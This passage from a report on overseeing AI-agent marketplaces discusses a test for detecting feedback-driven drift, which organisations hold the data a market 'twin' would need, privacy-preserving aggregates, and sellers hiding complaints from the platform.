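In simulations, the test detected strong effects in nearly every run and did better when each trial lasted longer. But long trials worked badly when sudden outside changes came more often than the swaps. When there was no effect, the test reported an effect in up to 20% of runs, although the researchers had set its significance level at 1%.

They compared it with two standard detectors. ADWIN, which monitors the incoming data for changes, detected most of the drift but can't identify its cause. DDM, which monitors the error rate for increases, detected none of it because the feedback made the system's predictions more accurate. An operator who watches only accuracy could therefore miss that the system is steering its users.

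The test has serious limits for a market. It failed completely on credit-card data in which only 0.17% of payments were fraudulent, and fraud on a platform may be just as rare. It also works poorly once people have finished adapting, because the data then stop changing, so operators should run it soon after release. No real data with known feedback exist, so the researchers had to add the feedback themselves. And the test requires operators to make wrong decisions deliberately, which might be acceptable when choosing which of two similar restaurants to list first but not when deciding whether to block a suspicious payment.

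### Who holds the data

A twin of an agent market would need data from several organisations, some of them competitors.

| Data | Likely holder |
|---|---|
| Searches, offers and orders | The platform |
| Agents' instructions, memory and tools | The companies that operate them |
| Changes to the underlying model | The model's supplier |
| Refunds and disputed payments | Banks and payment companies |
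| Whether the purchase met the customer's needs | The customer |

A platform can require some of this data as a condition of entry, much as the EU required fuel meters in new cars. It has less power over banks and model suppliers, and none over deals that agents make elsewhere. Some data also arrives late or changes afterwards. Oswald and colleagues note that statistical offices may revise economic figures months or years after publishing them, and a customer may take weeks to discover a fraud.

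Privacy limits how detailed live data can be. Malleson and colleagues argue that the benefits of a better crowd model don't justify tracking individuals, and propose using anonymous totals, such as the number of people passing a barrier. However, different behaviour can produce the same total. For example, 100 orders on a shopping platform could come from 100 customers who each bought once or from 10 who each bought ten times. If the platform then limited each customer to three orders, the total would stay at 100 in the first case and fall to 30 in the second. The platform could distinguish these cases without identifying anyone by also publishing how many customers placed one order, two orders and so on.

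Participants may change what they report once they know how the platform uses it. Suppose sellers learn that complaints lower their ranking, and they persuade 30% of dissatisfied customers to accept a private refund instead of complaining. In the first example, the platform would then record the true number of 130 complaints as 91. The filter would lower its forecast from 100 to 92.8, still with a standard deviation of 8.9. The true number would be more than four standard deviations away, and further data of the same kind would only narrow the twin's uncertainty around the wrong number.

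The platform could estimate the hidden share by contacting a random sample of customers directly. If the sample showed that 30% of problems never reached the platform, dividing 91 by 0.7 would recover the 130. The platform would have to repeat the survey, because the share will change as sellers find other ways to keep complaints private. Monitoring can also make sellers more honest, so the twin's data may not reliably predict how sellers behave without it.
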